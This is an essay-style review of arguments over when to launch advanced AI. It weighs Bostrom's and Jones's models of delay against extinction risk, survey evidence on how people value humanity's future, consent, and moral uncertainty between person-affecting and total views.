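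The danger is that we hurry to build AGI and then nobody pauses before launching it. In that scenario, launching AGI as soon as it existed would carry a 20 per cent risk, which five years of ordinary safety work would have reduced to about 15 per cent. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he says any lead is currently a few months at most, much shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. A government could impose a longer pause, but he warns that this might push the work into the military or to less cooperative countries, or that the pause might become permanent.

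He also considers replacing a fixed pause with a series of safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines usually could not distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, but they still improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. The tests help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to call it off.

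### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk is worth taking for economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year for as long as we run it, but each year of running it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With log utility, a standard assumption on which every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, we should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, at a one-in-three risk of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, we should never run it.

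Most economists who use such models assume that people are at least this averse to risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (log utility corresponds to 1), well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. It is then optimal to run the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent, and even infinite wealth would not justify much more risk. In a second model, where the whole risk comes at once, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption is about 7 per cent.

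With 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk in the second model rises from about 5 per cent to 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. A person who is already rich gains little from more money but can still gain a lot from another hundred years of life. This supports the emphasis on medicine in the argument for speed. It also means that the argument is much weaker, at least for people who are fairly averse to risk, if AI makes us rich but does little for our health.

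Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people born after the decision, so he is not using a person-affecting view. Including them makes no difference to most of his figures. In the second model, the only effect of births is to offset part of the discount rate, and he sets the remainder at 1 per cent a year. A planner who ignored births and discounted the future at 1 per cent would therefore get the same results.

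One of his findings does depend on future people. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate rises above 90 per cent. He attributes this to the great many people in later generations, who would all benefit from living longer. To get this result for existing people alone, one would have to value later years of life more than earlier ones.

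Jones assumes that we can either use AI as it is or leave it alone. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's first model to include a pause for safety work. In his model, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by a tenth can be worth the lost growth, but only if extra wealth keeps much of its value. He also calculated the best length for a pause but later reported an error, and his corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

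Spending money can also reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

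Faster safety research would also greatly benefit existing people in Bostrom's basic model. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, raising the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years but cuts the risk at launch from 18.6 to 3.4 per cent.

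## Whether existing people's preferences and consent change the answer

The timing models show which launch date gives people now alive the most expected years of life. Deciding what anyone should do on that basis requires assuming that these people want to maximize their expected years and that nobody needs to ask them. Bostrom is cautious here, writing that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He still condenses it into advice about moving fast and then pausing, and his critics object that readers will take the advice without the caution.

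### What existing people want

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bostrom's paper that ordinary people care about much that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can accommodate all of this, because it leaves open what is good for a person. If getting what she wants is part of it, and she wants humanity to continue, then extinction is worse for her than her own death would be. The future then counts after all, through the wishes of the living. (Philosophers dispute whether anything that happens after we die can be good or bad for us.)

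Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thought AI could help people understand the world, since most of today's technology is already a black box to them. He put the wish for happy children alongside the wish to keep one's parents alive, which favours an earlier launch. But he left the wish for the world not to end, which counts most strongly against an early launch, to a possible later paper on existential risk.

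Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, proposed two tests. In one, everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He was confident that almost any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. But if only the length and happiness of existing lives matter, hardly anything has gone wrong.

His other test applies the reasoning to earlier generations, who would have had to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose the Romans had been offered lives of 1,400 years at a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, accepting would have been the better choice, and we would probably not exist. Habryka compared this outlook to that of someone willing to kill anybody to avoid dying. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because people who devote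 much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views.

Bostrom replied that he was examining one component of ethics at a time, as he had in earlier papers on the impersonal view. He also thought that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their current citizens than all possible future people. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and they leave large debts behind. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. He is right, and the case for speed depends on being indifferent to whether future people exist.

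Barnett doubted that people care enough about humanity's long-term future to put it ahead of avoiding Alzheimer's or keeping their parents alive. His best evidence is a survey. He also pointed to falling birth rates, to how little people save, and to voters who prefer cheap fuel to a stable climate, but these are weak evidence about how people regard extinction. A couple can stop at one child, for example, and still be appalled at the thought of there being no more children anywhere.

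### What people say about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment of Parfit's, asking people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the gap between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

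Other participants saw different versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing 80 per cent of its members. The last described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

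| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Barnett cites the result for the plain question, but that result does not show that people give humanity's future no weight. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion. Extinction kills the other 1.6 billion as well and ends humanity. Someone who valued humanity's future at four billion lives would put that additional loss at 5.6 billion, still less than the first 6.4 billion. So the majority's answer is compatible with caring a great deal about the future, though not with valuing it at 10²³ lives.

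Of the futures described to respondents, the wonderful one is closest to what advocates of speed expect from superintelligence. Large majorities of people who had that future in mind thought losing it was worse than losing 80 per cent of the world's population. Schubert and colleagues warn that answers to the plain question may not be people's considered views, partly because respondents often overlook the long term. In both national samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

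The sterility version comes closest to Habryka's first test, and it only partly supports him. Just under half of the British participants found universal sterility uniquely bad. Among Americans, 29 per cent did, and the difference from the plain question was not statistically significant.

Evidence about people's priorities supports Barnett's argument better. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that an American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the paper's other surveys, however, over two-thirds of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. People's reasons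 for thinking extinction bad also went beyond the deaths, and among the strongest were the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

In a separate forum discussion, three people guessed how much existential risk would be acceptable, by common-sense standards, to avoid a year's delay. Their answers were 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Counting deaths gives 0.75 per cent, near the top of that range. None of them had data, but the person who said 0.1 per cent argued that most people care more about children growing up than about defeating old age.

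### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people would take the gamble. If you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that they would find the question absurd and not agree to even 1 per cent. Overriding their preferences because they are confused about what is good for them would be paternalism, and Häggström does not favour paternalism that may well kill everyone.

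He therefore asks for informed consent. Requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he settles for a solid majority of the world's population. A public statement signed by Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and others sets a similar condition. As Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

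Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. When Kulveit complained that it hands the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably decides, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, which left the question of how people might want to influence them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but his comparison with surgery fails on consent. A heart patient can avoid the risk of an operation by refusing it, while someone who refuses superintelligence still runs the same risk as everybody else if others launch it.

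American opinion falls short of the majority Häggström wants. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters that the communications firm Bryson Gillette carried out in late September 2026. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the poll defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 per cent thought that humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters do not necessarily want a ban, however. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, 66 per cent chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems, and 21 per cent chose the ban.

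Opposing the companies is also different from turning down a longer life at a stated risk, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people whose consent Häggström has in mind. His rule requires majority consent for launching but not for waiting, although the people who will die during a delay have not agreed to the delay either. To justify that, he would need some moral difference between killing people and failing to save them.

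### Killing and letting die

Commenting on Bostrom's paper, Barnett wrote that pausing AI would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people. Another reader objected to the word "harm". You can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but you can't sue a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered the cure, though you may be angry with her. Most people would say that the disease killed you, no matter who had slowed down research.

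Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him saving your life, because it uses force to block somebody else's help rather than merely declining to help. The reader agreed that the patient is harmed, but denied that the force explains why, since a surgeon who freely walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire, the reader added, harms the scientist but not everyone who might have benefited from her work, because people generally have no right to discoveries that nobody has made yet.

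Barnett has a point about force, since somebody who stops a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer does more than fail to help. But the surgeon in his example endangers only the patient. If the operation had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the hospital, the other patients could reasonably stop it, even though this patient would die. Pausing AI resembles stopping that operation unless, as Barnett believes, the risk is very low.

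A failed launch, on the other hand, resembles the factory, because the developers would have released something that killed people who were not otherwise about to die. If killing one person is as bad as letting ten die, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.75. People disagree about the right ratio, and a strict utilitarian would put it at one to one.

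Another critic of the paper illustrated the same difficulty with a hypothetical deal. Suppose superintelligence could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years but would kill the other 97 per cent. The average would be 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 they have left now, so taking the deal is the better choice under the simplest model. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Yet it is better for humanity's future than a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

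Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. But this distinction also weakens the case for speed. If it matters whether we kill people or allow them to die, deaths from disease during a pause should count for less than deaths from a launch. And "allowing progress to continue" fits a government that declines to intervene better than it fits the company that launches the system.

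### Who gains from an early launch

The models add up the interests of everyone alive, but there can be only one launch date, and it will suit some people much better than others. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, someone with eight years left to live should want the launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. The true gap is probably wider, because the formula assumes a constant death rate, which exaggerates how soon young people die.

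The sick are in the same position as the old. Bostrom argues that the poor also benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain from a world of abundance. Although poor countries have younger populations, their life expectancy is low enough that their people have, on average, fewer years left in which to wait than people in rich countries.

Many theories of social policy give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, this shortens the best delay before launching advanced AI. By how much depends on how age affects who counts as worse off. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a child of 10 and a man of 20 who will both die at 30, and a single dose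 of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the child has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years.

The view that about seventy years make a full life would lengthen the wait most. On this view, dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, which Bostrom compares to a cup that one cannot usefully keep filling. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth little, so superintelligence offers less. Because the old have already had their share of life and the young could still lose decades that count, giving priority to the worse off favours the young, and therefore a later launch.

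Bostrom thinks that people who consider seventy or eighty years of life enough are confusing age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people value the time they have left, even in poor health. It is weaker evidence of whether they would value another thousand years. If many people do think seventy or eighty years is enough, their preferences favour a longer wait, even if Bostrom is right that they are mistaken. Overruling them would be the paternalism Häggström objects to.

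People's concern for their families might reduce the conflict. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. One participant in the forum discussion about common sense guessed instead that people would give preventing the deaths of children and younger adults five to ten times the weight of letting others live to 130, in which case concern for others would favor a later launch.

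### If the person-affecting view gets part of the weight

Bostrom told his critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggested that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how plausible we find it. Habryka would give it almost no seats, while another critic thought it deserved a bit of weight.

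A simpler way to handle moral uncertainty is to multiply the value at stake under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results. If a life counts the same under every theory, the total view almost automatically determines the answer, even for someone who thinks it is very unlikely to be true. At a probability of one in a million, 10²³ future lives still far outweigh everyone now alive.

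Treating extinction as equally bad on both theories, and then dividing the weight between them, prevents this. On the total view, a delay of a few decades does almost no harm compared with extinction. Adding this weighting to Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, gives the following waits.

| Weight on the person-affecting view | Best wait | Risk at launch |
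|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 19% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 17% |
| 50% | 7 years | 9% |
| 10% | 26 years | 1% |

If the two theories get equal weight, the best wait is about ten times as long as on the person-affecting view alone. The exact figures depend on treating extinction as equally bad on both theories, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

Delegates in a moral parliament could also bargain. Delegates for people now living and delegates for the total view would both vote for more safety research, since it benefits the living too. The delegates for the living would most want to avoid years of delay that make AI hardly any safer. The total-view delegates could agree to skip that delay if doing so added no risk, and ask in return for a longer pause just before launch, when Bostrom expects each month of delay to reduce the risk most.
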